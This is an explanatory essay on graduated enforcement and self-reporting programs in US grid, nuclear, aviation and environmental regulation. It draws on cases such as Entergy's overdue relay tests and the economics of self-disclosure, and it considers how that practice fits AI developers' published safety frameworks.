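# Graduated enforcement for breaches of safety commitments: practice in critical infrastructure and its fit for AI developers

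## What a safety breach is and who enforces against it

Under graduated enforcement, a regulator's response to a breach of safety rules grows with the breach's risk, intent and repetition. In the United States, the regulators of power grids, nuclear plants, aviation and industrial pollution all use versions of it. A company that finds, reports and repairs a small lapse may avoid a fine, while one that breaks a rule knowingly or repeatedly risks heavy fines and, in some industries, its license. Lawmakers have recently begun to attach penalties to the safety promises that AI developers publish, and it is unclear how well a design from older industries would fit AI developers.

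A safety breach is a failure to meet a safety duty that a regulator set or the company publicly promised to meet, even if nobody is hurt. For example, the owner of a wind farm missed a deadline for testing its protection equipment (North American Electric Reliability Corporation [NERC], 2019). When the owner ran the tests, 11 of 12 components were sound, but one battery cell showed voltages as much as 83% below normal. In a fault, that battery could have caused the plant to lose its whole output. Missing the deadline was a breach even though this never happened.

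### An overdue relay test, from discovery to closure

Entergy is a utility that serves parts of Arkansas, Mississippi, Texas and Louisiana. On March 14, 2022, its technicians were servicing relays at the Hot Springs substation and asked about the neighboring panels. Relays detect faults on a line and trip the circuit breakers. *Entergy Noncompliant with PRC-005-6 R3 Resulting in Penalty of $141,000*, an account by the compliance consultancy Certrec, says that a planner then looked up the work orders and found that the maintenance software had stopped issuing them for four panels, because staff had suspended the panels by mistake during an upgrade. The panels held 18 relays. Entergy had last tested them in October 2013, and the six-year limit between tests had run out at the end of 2019.

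Entergy finished the overdue tests by April 9, 2022, and filed a self-report with SERC, the regional body that enforces grid standards in the southeastern states. According to NERC's *Registered Entity Self-Report and Mitigation Plan User Guide* (2024), companies should file a self-report as soon as practical, typically within three months of discovering the problem, and explain how they found it, what caused it, how far it extends and what risk it posed.

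Entergy took much longer to find out how far the breach extended than to make the original repair. Staff started with 1,119 suspended panels across the system, narrowed them to 208 at substations with the same kind of upgrade, and found eight more untested relays. They also found two unrelated errors. A battery test had been done 13 days late after being rescheduled several times, and someone had wrongly labeled ten relays as outside the standard. Entergy completed the last overdue test on December 14, 2023. The breach had lasted 1,808 days, counted from the earliest missed deadline.

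SERC and Entergy settled the case for a penalty of $141,000, avoiding a contested proceeding. SERC counted four earlier lapses against the company and, as Certrec reports, gave it credit for cooperating, reporting promptly, admitting the breach and agreeing to settle. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises the enforcement system, then approved the settlement, according to RTO Insider's *Entergy to Pay SERC $141K for Standard Violations* (2024).

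Paying a penalty does not close a case. Texas RE, SERC's counterpart in Texas, requires every company in breach to submit either a formal remediation plan or a description of what it did to fix the problem and keep it from recurring, which grid regulators call mitigation. Someone other than the responsible staff then has to verify that the work was done, and this can happen long afterward. In November 2016 a dispatcher at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, left a flow limit at 1,300 megawatts when the operating plan called for 650. The breach ended that afternoon. Bonneville completed its mitigation in April 2017, and the western regional body verified it only in January 2018 (NERC, 2019). Bonneville paid no fine, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2014 that grid regulators cannot impose monetary penalties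 on federal agencies.

### Four regimes and their powers

The comparisons with AI draw on four American regimes. They divide the work of enforcement quite differently.

| Regime | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who fines | Who can stop operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | NERC drafts, FERC approves | Six regional entities, under NERC and FERC | Regional entities and NERC, subject to FERC review; FERC directly in some cases | Nobody by revoking a license; regional entities and NERC can order urgent remedial action |
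| Nuclear plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC | NRC | NRC, by suspending or revoking a license |
| Aviation | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA | FAA; federal courts in the largest cases | FAA, by suspending or revoking certificates or grounding aircraft |
| Environment | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), alongside the states | EPA and the states | EPA, the states and the courts | Courts, by injunction; EPA, by emergency order under some statutes |

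The grid has the most layers of enforcement. NERC is a private nonprofit corporation, and its standards bind utilities because section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives FERC the authority to approve and enforce them. FERC (2013) cited that section in an order against Entergy. A penalty starts with a regional entity, goes through NERC and reaches FERC as a notice. Approval usually means that FERC decides not to review the penalty further. In its *Notice* (2012) of September 28, for example, FERC said it "will not further review" four penalty filings from August 31. A utility that disagrees with the regional entity can contest the finding, the penalty or the remediation plan.

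FERC can also investigate and fine on its own, and its fines have been larger. In the 2013 case, Entergy paid $975,000, more than any fine that NERC and the regional entities had imposed by themselves up to then. The National Law Review contrasted this with fines of $25 million for Florida Power and Light and $3.9 million for PacifiCorp. It suggested that Entergy may have paid less because its case came from an audit, while the other two followed events in which customers lost power.

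One agency, the NRC, handles almost all nuclear enforcement. It writes the regulations, licenses the plants and stations resident inspectors at them. It usually issues notices of violation and fines, but Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* lists stronger measures: orders that modify, suspend or revoke a license, and orders that bar individuals from the industry, either for a fixed period or permanently. NERC and the regional entities have nothing comparable to the NRC's power over licenses. Registration with NERC is an obligation, so removing it would free a utility from its duties rather than punish it, and a utility that stopped operating would leave its customers without electricity.

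Like the NRC, the FAA both grants permission to operate and inspects those who hold it. Airlines, manufacturers, repair stations, pilots and mechanics all need its certificates, so it can act against individuals as well as companies. In an emergency it can suspend or revoke a certificate immediately, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency.

The EPA shares its work more widely than the other three. It writes national rules under laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, while state agencies issue many of the permits and carry out many of the inspections. The EPA can impose penalties itself in smaller cases, but it refers larger ones to the Department of Justice, which sues in federal court. A judge can order a polluter to change or halt its operations.

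### The enforcement pyramid

The standard account of why regulators should hold so many different powers is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. It describes a regulator's options as a pyramid, with the most frequently used at the base. The regulator first tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then moves up through civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of the license and, at the tip, permanent revocation. Fines deter companies that weigh costs against benefits. The top layers are for companies that neither persuasion nor penalties have changed, and revocation incapacitates them by removing their ability to offend.

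Their argument starts with why companies comply. Some obey the law only when it is profitable, but most obey most of the time because it is the law, and the same executive can act on either motive in different situations. Companies that are looking only for profit will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that mainly punishes offends companies that comply out of duty, teaches the industry to fight every case and spends its budget on litigation. They remark that mining inspectors who work this way will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also makes people less willing to tell inspectors about problems. Braithwaite had watched mine safety directors and heads of nursing take inspectors aside to point out problems that head office would not pay to fix, which people rarely do when an inspector arrives as an adversary.

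They took from game theory a rule for switching between the two styles. The political scientist John Scholz had modeled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. He proposed tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it until it cooperates again.

The case for graduated sanctions depends on credibility, because tit-for-tat itself needs only one punishment. Suppose an agency's only real power is to take a television station off the air. The public would accept that only for an extraordinary offense, so the station can ignore the threat in ordinary disputes. Ayres and Braithwaite give an example with five offenses of increasing seriousness and two sanctions, both suited to the middle of the range. The minor offenses go unpunished because either sanction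 would seem excessive, and the worst offense is not deterred because a bold enough company can gain more from it than either sanction would take away. A graduated range of sanctions closes both gaps. It also discourages stalling, because the sanctions escalate while a company drags out negotiations.

In 2012 Florida Power & Light reported that it had finished maintenance on a substation battery four days late. The battery was working and had an alarm, according to White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports*, and the regional entity judged the risk minimal. NERC's informational filing for that docket disposed of 62 such items together as "remediated issues," and the companies themselves certified that they had completed the repairs. A uniform penalty would have been the same for those four days as for Entergy's 1,808, or at most a daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Either way, it would have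 ignored the alarm, the self-report and Entergy's four earlier lapses. Purely cooperative oversight would have given Entergy only advice, even after a fifth lapse.

Uniform penalties are predictable and leave officials little room to go easy on a friend. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that automatic punishment signals commitment, and they keep it as a last resort for whole industries that will not cooperate. They also concede that friendly dealings between regulator and company can end in capture, where the agency comes to serve the industry it polices. Their remedy is to include a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, in those dealings. In *Responsive regulation*, his later summary of the idea, Braithwaite holds that money will corrupt the process without a third party.

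Their boldest claim is that a more severe maximum sanction leads to gentler regulation, because companies settle early when they know how harsh the penalties could become. The evidence for this was thin in 1992. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the authors acknowledged that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. The threat of sanctions can also weaken for political reasons. EPA enforcement under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27% of its 1977 peak, although the statute was still in place, and in 1984 it was 30% above the 1977 level.

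The NRC's recent enforcement record at least has the shape of the pyramid. Of its 71 escalated actions in 2025, Morgan Lewis counts 56 that ended in a notice without a fine and 12 that carried a fine, with proposed fines totaling $203,400. The agency takes the large share of notices without fines as a sign that most licensees find and correct their own violations. That may be so, but a lenient regulator would produce similar figures, and later research on escalation has to separate the two explanations.

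### When the company writes the rule

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid, for choosing how to regulate an industry. Self-regulation is at the base, and detailed government commands with automatic punishment are at the tip. Just above the base is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, and the state ratifies them and steps in when the company fails to enforce them. An early version of the grid's relay standard worked in a way close to this. Under it, Ameren, a utility based in St. Louis, missed test intervals that it had set for itself in its maintenance program. The lapse affected 42 of its 11,582 devices, according to White & Case, and counted as a breach of the federal standard. The version that Entergy breached prescribes maximum intervals for everyone.

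An AI safety framework is a published document in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, describes how the company will test for them, and commits the company to certain protections before it releases a model with those capabilities. The main difference from the four regimes is that the company writes the rule it may later breach. It chooses how strict and precise the rule is, and can revise it, whereas Entergy could not extend its six-year deadline for testing a relay. Once breaches carry penalties, the developer also has a reason to promise less. Enforced self-regulation guards against this by requiring the state to ratify the rules, so an official can send back a weak one before anyone relies on it.

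## Why companies report their own breaches

SERC learned about the untested relays at Hot Springs from Entergy. A company's staff see far more of its work than any inspector does, so regulators in all four industries depend on such reports. Reporting is risky for the company because it gives the regulator evidence for a penalty. The NRC addresses this risk with a credit in its penalty calculation. The EPA, the FAA and the grid regulators run programs under which a company that reports may pay little or nothing, and each limits who can use its program.

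### What a reported breach should cost

The standard economic account comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. They started from a model in which the regulator catches only some offenders, and added the option of confessing. Call the chance of detection p and the fine for a detected breach f. A company that stays silent expects to pay p times f on average. If the regulator charges a lower fine, r, for a breach that the company reports, a company that cares only about its expected costs will report when

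r ≤ pf

Suppose an unreported breach has a 20% chance (p) of being discovered and would then bring a $10 million fine (f). Staying silent costs the company $2 million on average, so it will report if the fine for a reported breach (r) is $2 million or less. Setting r at exactly $2 million preserves deterrence, because the expected cost of a breach stays the same. A smaller fine would still bring in reports, but it would also make breaches cheaper. If r were $500,000, a company could plan a breach that earns it $1 million, report it, and keep half the profit.

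Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages in such a scheme. The regulator saves money because it does not have to detect the companies that report, and those companies face a definite penalty rather than the risk of one. If a regulator inspects one in five of 100 companies, it makes 20 inspections. If 20 of those companies are in breach and all of them report it, the regulator can inspect one in five of the remaining 80 and make only 16. It cannot stop inspecting altogether, because the risk of being caught is why the companies reported.

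Some breaches keep doing harm until someone repairs them. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, pointed out that a company that does not report such a breach pays to clean it up only if the regulator catches it. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching each one, four out of five unreported breaches would continue. Companies that report can be required to clean up every time, which is a benefit even if the regulator collects no more in fines than before.

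Both arguments are about a company that knows it is in breach. But companies often have to search for breaches, which costs money. Suppose an internal audit costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a breach like the one above. If the fine for a reported breach is $2 million, the audit gains the company nothing, because it would pay the same in fines on average if it didn't look. The audit covers its cost only if it saves at least $1 million for each breach it finds, so r can be at most $1 million. Regulators therefore have a reason to charge less than pf when a company has searched for its own breaches, even though the lower fine weakens deterrence.

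### When a full waiver is too small

The regulator's fine may be a small part of what a company loses by reporting. Customers may leave, injured people may sue, and other agencies may open cases of their own. Kaplow and Shavell's condition leaves these costs out, but a simple extension of it can include them. Let L stand for the follow-on liability that arises whenever the breach becomes known, whoever reveals it. A company that reports pays r + L. One that stays silent pays f + L if the regulator catches it and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p(f + L). It reports when

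r ≤ pf − (1 − p)L

In the example, the limit is $2 million minus 0.8 times L, the follow-on liability. Liability of $1 million lowers the limit to $1.2 million, and liability of $2.5 million lowers it to zero. If liability is any higher, even waiving the whole penalty won't persuade companies to report, and the regulator would have to pay them to do so. If the regulator requires a clean-up from every company it knows to be in breach, the cost of that clean-up enters the formula in the same way as L.

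| Chance of detection | Highest reported fine if L is zero | L at which a full waiver stops working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| 0.2 | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 0.5 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 0.8 | $8 million | $40 million |

*The fine for a detected breach is $10 million throughout.*

The last column rises much faster than the chance of detection. A regulator that has waived the whole fine can't discount it further, but it can still inspect more often, raise the fine for concealed breaches, or reduce L. Confidentiality reduces L, and a settlement without an admission may too.

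The extension probably overstates the case for silence in one respect, because courts and customers may treat a concealed breach more harshly than a reported one. Suppose that L is $2.5 million for a company that reports and $7.5 million for one that the regulator catches. The expected cost of silence is then 0.2 times $17.5 million, or $3.5 million, so the company would accept a fine of up to $1 million for a breach it reports. A company's lawyers can only guess at these figures, and they may also disagree about p. The more confident a company is that nobody will find its breach, the less reason it has to report it.

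### The EPA's nine conditions

The EPA divides a civil penalty into an amount for the gravity of the violation and an amount that recovers what the company gained by not complying. Under its Audit Policy, a company that meets nine conditions pays none of the gravity amount. The agency can still collect the economic benefit, so a company that saved money by delaying a pollution control may have to give up the savings. The EPA also commits not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that disclose a criminal violation and meet the applicable conditions.

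| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| An environmental audit or compliance management system found the violation | Full credit for a lucky find by a company that was not looking |
| Legally required monitoring, sampling or auditing did not find it | Credit for a search that the company already had to make |
| The company disclosed it in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner where the law says so | Waiting to see whether an inspector notices |
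| The company acted before a regulator would probably have learned of it from an investigation or a third party | Confessing once detection is nearly certain |
| The company corrected it within 60 days of discovery, in most cases | Getting the waiver while the pollution continues |
| The company took steps against recurrence | Repairing the damage and leaving the cause in place |
| No same or closely related violation occurred at the facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the owner's facilities in the past five | Treating the waiver as a standing permit |
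| The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no possible imminent and substantial danger, and broke no specific term of an order or consent agreement | Waiving penalties for the gravest cases and for broken undertakings to the government |
| The company cooperates | Disclosing the violation but holding back the details |

A company that fails only the first condition still has 75% of the gravity part of its fine taken off. In the running example, suppose that $1 million of the $10 million fine is economic benefit and $9 million is gravity. A company whose audit found the violation would pay $1 million if it reported, less than the $2 million average cost of staying silent, so it reports. A company that found the same violation by chance would pay $3.25 million if it reported, so it stays silent. Limiting the reduction to 75% for such companies rewards those that have an audit program,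 but where detection is unlikely, it may leave violations found by chance unreported.

EPA (2000) revised the 1995 policy and lengthened the disclosure period to 21 days. The period starts when anyone who works for the facility or acts on its behalf has objectively reasonable grounds to think that a violation may have occurred. A technician's knowledge is enough, so head office cannot gain time by not asking, and a company whose staff are slow to report problems may miss the deadline before its lawyers hear of the violation. The correction deadline is harder to meet when a breach extends across many sites. Entergy, for example, needed 21 months to find and test all its relays.

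An audit also creates a record that investigators could use, so a cautious company might prefer not to audit. The EPA has therefore had a policy since 1986 of not routinely requesting companies' audit reports.

Companies that have just bought a facility get special terms because they did not cause the violations they inherit. The EPA reported in 2015 that industry had called acquisitions a good time to disclose violations, since buyers are already examining how the plant operates. L may also be lower for new owners, who can blame their predecessors. A separate policy eliminates or significantly reduces penalties for businesses with 100 or fewer employees.

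The nine conditions were still on the EPA's website in mid-2026. Most companies now disclose civil violations through an online portal, which processes routine ones automatically. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, warns that a disclosure resolves only the federal violation and reduces only the federal penalty. The company has to settle any breach of state law separately, under that state's rules, so even a complete EPA waiver can leave part of L in place.

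### Twenty-four hours at the FAA

Under the FAA's current guidance, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), an airline must report an apparent violation immediately, and no later than 24 hours after detecting it. If the FAA accepts the report and the airline completes the agreed repairs, the FAA takes no action against the airline. Repair stations, flight schools and other certificate holders can also use the program.

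Companies can meet this short deadline because the first notice requires little information. The company briefly describes the apparent violation, estimates how long it went undetected, confirms that it has stopped and names the person responsible for the fix. It then submits a written report with a detailed plan within ten business days of the FAA's response, or within 30 calendar days if the plan takes longer to develop. If no rule was broken, the FAA closes the file. Companies can therefore report a suspected violation before they finish investigating it.

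One of four further conditions is that the violation was neither intentional nor reckless. The FAA considers a violation intentional if someone deliberately acts, or fails to act, knowing that a rule forbids it, and reckless if it shows gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a full waiver would let a company plan a breach and then confess without penalty. This condition prevents that only to the extent that inspectors can tell a planned breach from a mistake.

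The violation must also not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to hold its certificate, since a waiver would otherwise protect an airline that should not be flying. The company must have stopped the conduct at once, so that it cannot report a breach and then continue it. Finally, it must develop what the FAA calls a comprehensive fix, with a schedule and a final self-audit to test whether the changes worked.

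The FAA does not ordinarily accept a report that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. It makes exceptions for violations it learned of through an employee safety-reporting program or during a joint audit with the company. Without the first exception, an airline that encouraged its pilots to report problems could lose its own waiver when they did.

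The program also protects employees. A mechanic who broke a rule because the airline's procedures were defective can avoid a penalty, provided the breach was neither intentional nor reckless, the mechanic told the employer immediately, and the employer then immediately told the FAA about both the breach and the defective procedure.

The FAA is more flexible than the EPA about repeat violations. It decides case by case and looks at the root cause, since two breaches of the same regulation may have different causes. A 2012 statute requires the agency to confirm that neither an inspector nor the company has previously revealed a violation with the same root causes.

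A company takes a considerable risk when it reports a breach. If the FAA rejects the report for not meeting the conditions, it investigates the breach and may use the whole report as evidence, unless it finds that no violation occurred. Suppose that in the running example, ignoring follow-on liability, rejection leads to the full $10 million fine and acceptance to none. Staying silent costs $2 million on average, so the company should report only if it thinks the chance of acceptance is at least 80%. Vague conditions would discourage reports even if the FAA applied them generously, which may be one reason the agency defines its terms and lets inspectors send an incomplete report back for more information.

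The FAA also does more than the EPA to reduce L. An FAA order (2006) protects information in these reports from public release, and any other government agency that wants it must first promise in writing to protect it in the same way. According to Shackelford's *FAA will not disclose information from the voluntary disclosure reporting program* (2006), a law firm's note on the order, the agency reasoned that releasing the information would discourage companies from volunteering it, as the extended model predicts. But confidentiality also prevents passengers and journalists from checking whether the FAA accepted a report that it should have rejected. Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about capture applies with some force when a regulator waives penalties in private. The FAA's main safeguard is an internal requirement that a senior manager agree with an inspector's decision to accept a report and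 later to close it.

In May 2026 the agency began to phase in another way for airlines and charter operators to report their own breaches. The FAA's *Interim Guidance for Accepting a Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026) lets participating companies manage a disclosure within the safety management system that federal rules already require of airlines and will require of charter operators by May 2027. The 24-hour limit and the four other conditions stay the same. The company bases the repair timetable on its own risk assessment, in coordination with the inspector, so that it fixes serious problems first. In exchange, inspectors get access to the company's system, and the company cannot make them sign a nondisclosure agreement. The FAA plans to update its main guidance about a year after the notice.

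### Reports and logs on the grid

Grid regulators promise less in advance. NERC tells the regional entities to consider whether a company reported its own breach and corrected it voluntarily, but leaves the amount of credit to their judgment. A company that takes more than three months to report has to explain the delay, and undue delay can affect the penalty and how the case is closed. Companies also have to say whether they found the breach while preparing for an audit. If they did, the regional entity decides whether the report deserves credit, since the auditors might have found the breach a few weeks later. An EPA condition would disqualify many of these reports, but under NERC's approach a company can still receive credit if it found more than an audit would have.

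A company that passes a review of its internal controls has an easier way to report minimal-risk breaches. It can record them in a log instead of filing a separate self-report for each. For each breach, it describes what happened, how much risk the breach posed and how it responded. FERC approved this procedure, with conditions, in February 2015 as part of a move toward risk-based enforcement. Texas RE collects the logs quarterly and was still offering the program in 2026. *Self-logging Program* (2025), from WECC, the regional entity for the western states, lists Arizona Public Service and the operator of California's grid among the program's participants.

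Regulators presume that a logged breach will end as a "compliance exception," recorded without a fine or an enforcement action. Under NERC's *Self-Logging Program User Guide* (2018), the company must complete its remediation within a year of publication. The breach generally does not count against the company later, and it joins the company's compliance history only if poor remediation leads to a serious violation. For a utility with hundreds of small deadlines, this protection may be worth more than the waived fine, because earlier lapses can weigh on a later case, as Entergy's settlement shows.

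The review of internal controls serves the same purpose as the EPA's systematic discovery condition, but it happens before a breach instead of after. It keeps out companies that could not reliably find their own errors or judge how serious they were. Companies may log only minimal-risk breaches, which stops them from logging a dangerous lapse among the trivial ones. The regional entity still checks each entry, and NERC and FERC have 60 days to review the result. The regional entity can also revoke a company's permission to self-log.

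NERC presents the early results as a success. In one annual review, FERC agreed with the risk rating of 124 of the 126 logged breaches it sampled, and regional entities processed logged breaches in about a third of the time they took for other compliance exceptions. NERC had also found no moderate or serious violation that resulted from a company's failure to fix a logged breach. FERC's review is good evidence that participants honestly rate the breaches they log, but its sample could not include breaches they left out of the log. The companies had also passed a screening for good controls before they joined, and the program was small, with about 250 logged breaches in its first three and a half years.

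### Do companies that report comply better?

The number of self-reports does not show why companies report their own breaches. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) attributes the number WECC receives to many factors, including the strength of companies' internal controls and new versions of standards. A company may report more because it breaks more rules or because it has become better at noticing breaches. Researchers have instead compared companies that disclosed with companies that did not, and most of this work concerns the EPA's Audit Policy.

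In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement measures. This fits the model, since a recent inspection should raise a manager's estimate of p. They also found that facilities disclosed more when they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. Both results suggest that disclosure depends on the threat of being caught as well as on good will.

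*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examines whether disclosure is a reliable sign that a company polices itself. It finds that regulators treated disclosure as such a sign and moved inspections away from facilities that had disclosed. Those facilities went on to improve their compliance. Fewer inspections could account for the better compliance record, because inspectors had fewer chances to find violations, but they do not so easily explain why the facilities' environmental performance also improved. The paper concludes that the facilities had earned the lighter oversight. However, companies choose whether to disclose, and a manager who has already decided to clean up a plant may disclose as part of that effort. The study supports using disclosure to decide where to inspect, but is weaker evidence that persuading a reluctant company to disclose would improve its behavior.

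Short and Toffel's earlier paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), gives a reason for that caution. The study followed a sample of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and tested when a commitment to self-regulate led to real improvement. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. The findings on surveillance and threats are close to Ayres and Braithwaite's view that regulators should keep their harsher powers in the background. The finding on poor compliers also supports the rules against repeat violations, since a waiver is least likely to change the companies that those rules exclude.

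The breaches that companies disclose may not be the ones that matter most. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency had detected through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor. They were more likely than detected ones to concern reporting duties, such as failing to file a form, and less likely to concern emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico questioned the EPA's claim that the number of disclosures proved the policy a success.

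The EPA has a partial defense, because its policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and so should produce a large share of minor cases. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, since an agency with limited staff is likely to pursue the worst violations it finds, which makes its ordinary cases more serious than violations in general. Even so, the extended model gives a reason to expect the same pattern among breaches that qualify. A missing form costs little to correct and rarely leads to a lawsuit, so a waiver is enough to get a company to report it. An illegal discharge may bring claims from neighbors and an expensive clean-up, so the company may stay silent even if the EPA would not fine it. Waivers therefore cannot replace inspections for breaches with large follow-on costs, and a regulator that inspects companies less because they disclose minor breaches has to watch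 for serious ones they don't disclose.

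## Sorting breaches by risk and intent

A regulator that rewards companies for reporting small breaches will receive many reports. The grid regulators took in 863 possible breaches in the first half of 2025, according to NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program and Organization Registration and Certification Program Mid-Year* (2025), and the companies' own controls had found nearly 80% of them. Staff cannot give each one the attention that SERC gave Entergy, so they sort breaches early and spend most of their effort on the serious ones. Grid regulators sort mainly by risk, while the NRC and the FAA also give great weight to intent.

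### Four tracks on the grid

*Navigating Noncompliance Resolution* (Landry, 2024), by an enforcement attorney at Texas RE, sets out the procedure step by step. In a preliminary screen, staff check whether the standard applies to the company, whether it was in force at the time, and whether an enforcement action is already open. They do not yet consider seriousness. Next, in the initial review, they make a first assessment, pick a provisional track and ask the company for any missing information. They then validate the case by gathering evidence, establishing the cause and the risk, and settling on a track. If the evidence shows that the company complied, they dismiss the case.

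Staff rate the risk as minimal, moderate or serious based on what the breach did to the grid and what it could have done. Working safeguards count in the company's favor. Florida Power & Light's overdue battery, which had an alarm, was a minimal-risk case.

| Track | Risk levels it can take | Fine | Effect on the company's compliance history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance Exception | Minimal | None | Does not count directly |
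| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal or moderate | None | Counts |
| Spreadsheet Notice of Penalty | Minimal or moderate | Yes, with a shorter procedure | Counts |
| Notice of Penalty | Minimal, moderate or serious | Yes, and larger | Counts |

The risk rating limits which tracks are possible but doesn't always determine which one is used. A serious breach can only go to a full Notice of Penalty, and a moderate one cannot be a Compliance Exception, but a minimal-risk breach could end up on any of the four tracks. For the two tracks with fines, Landry lists other factors staff consider, including whether the breach led to an event or actual harm, whether the company has fixed it, and the company's size and history. The one-year limit on remediation and the 60-day review for logged breaches apply to both of the lighter tracks.

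Few breaches now reach the three tracks heavier than Compliance Exceptions. NERC reports that less than 10% of the breaches processed in the first half of 2025 were moderate or serious, and regulators closed these through the heavier tracks. The rest posed minimal risk, the only level that qualifies for a Compliance Exception.

This is partly because some standards require companies to repeat the same tasks many times. Five of NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, which deal largely with cybersecurity, accounted for more than 800 reported breaches in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025*. The standard for testing relays and batteries, which Entergy breached, had the most reported breaches in the operations and planning category, with only 89. A utility with thousands of devices and passwords to maintain will miss a few deadlines even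 if it is careful.

Each year staff from NERC and FERC jointly check a sample of cases from the two lighter tracks. The latest review covered cases from October 2023 to September 2024 and found no major problems, according to PolicyRisk's *FERC Approves NERC's Electric Grid Enforcement Programs Review* (2025), which summarizes FERC's notice. RTO Insider's *FERC, NERC Praise Low-Risk Violation Handling* (2025) quotes NERC's conclusion that the programs "are meeting the commission's expectations." NERC helps to run the programs it is judging, so the finding is credible largely because FERC's staff took part. The samples are also small in absolute terms. For the previous review, staff examined 32 of 173 cases from the Find, Fix, Track and Report program, according to McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights*.

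The backlog also fell by nearly 50% in 2025, RTO Insider reports. MRO, the regional entity for the Midwest, had cut its own inventory of open cases by 82% over five years, to about one year's worth, and credits an overhaul of its internal procedures. It is working with NERC and the other regional entities to streamline processing further, so the tracks may change. A smaller backlog frees staff for serious cases, but it is weak evidence of good sorting, because regulators could also clear cases quickly by rating too many as minimal risk.

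### Severity levels and colors at nuclear plants

The NRC sorts violations under its Enforcement Policy, which is a statement of policy rather than a regulation, so the commissioners can depart from it in a particular case. *Notation Vote Response Sheet* records that the agency's chairman, Wright, approved a draft of the current version in 2025 with some edits. Under the draft, four factors determine how significant a violation is: its actual consequences, its potential consequences, its effect on the NRC's ability to oversee the company, and willfulness. A potential consequence counts if the violation created a credible path to an accident, a security failure or radiation exposure.

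| Severity level | Consequences that followed or could have followed | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A safety system failed when the plant needed it in a serious event |
| II | Significant | A safety system could not have worked for an extended period |
| III | Moderate | A safety system could not have worked for a relatively short period |
| IV | None, or barely appreciable | A lapse of more than minor concern |

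Minor violations fall below Level IV. The company must correct them, but inspectors do not normally document them. Levels II and III differ partly in how long the problem lasts, so a company that finds a broken backup system after a week may face a less severe level than one that takes a year to notice.

The NRC assigns most violations at operating power reactors a color instead of a severity level. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, its staff use risk analysis where they can to rate an inspection finding from green, the least significant, through white and yellow to red. A colored finding does not normally lead to a fine. The agency uses severity levels, and can consider a fine, if a violation had actual consequences, may have impaired the NRC's oversight, was willful, or was not connected to an inspection finding.

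The two systems can apply to the same event. If a worker willfully skips part of a repair and a pump later proves inoperable, the NRC can give the worker's conduct a severity level and the broken pump a color. This separates how much danger the plant was in from how the company behaved. According to the draft that Wright approved, the color may inform the severity level, but the severity level should not influence the color.

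The NRC usually treats a Level IV violation or a green finding as a non-cited violation, the nuclear counterpart of a Compliance Exception. The inspector records it, and the company does not have to reply. The conditions for this treatment depend on whether the NRC has inspected the company's corrective action program (its system for logging and fixing problems) and found it adequate.

A company with an approved program must enter the violation in it and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be willful. It also must not be a repeat that the NRC found and that resulted from an inadequate earlier fix, though this condition does not apply to green findings. A company without an approved program must have found the violation itself. If the NRC found it, the agency will normally issue a notice of violation, and the company must reply with the cause, the corrective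 steps and a date for full compliance.

The NRC may issue a notice even for a violation that such a company found itself, if the company learned of it from an event with an obvious cause or had an earlier chance to catch it. The EPA's Audit Policy withholds full credit for violations found by chance for a similar reason. Like the grid regulators, the NRC approves a company's controls before extending this trust, but it goes further, since a company with an approved program can get a non-cited violation for something an NRC inspector found.

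NRC (2026) announced the revised policy on February 27, 2026. The revision removed the verbal descriptions of the colors' meanings, updated several examples of severity levels and changed the guidance on actions against individuals. It also added separate sections on spent fuel storage installations and on lost or missing radioactive sources. In *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), Morgan Lewis expects the section on lost sources to encourage companies to respond faster when material goes missing. The NRC's list of changes does not mention the willfulness test or the conditions for non-cited violations.

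Staff find definitions of some of the colors in the agency's Enforcement Manual. NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records July revisions to the definitions of yellow and white. These changed how the agency describes its categories more than how it sorts violations, though a boundary between colors can matter a good deal to a plant whose finding is close to it.

### What counts as intent

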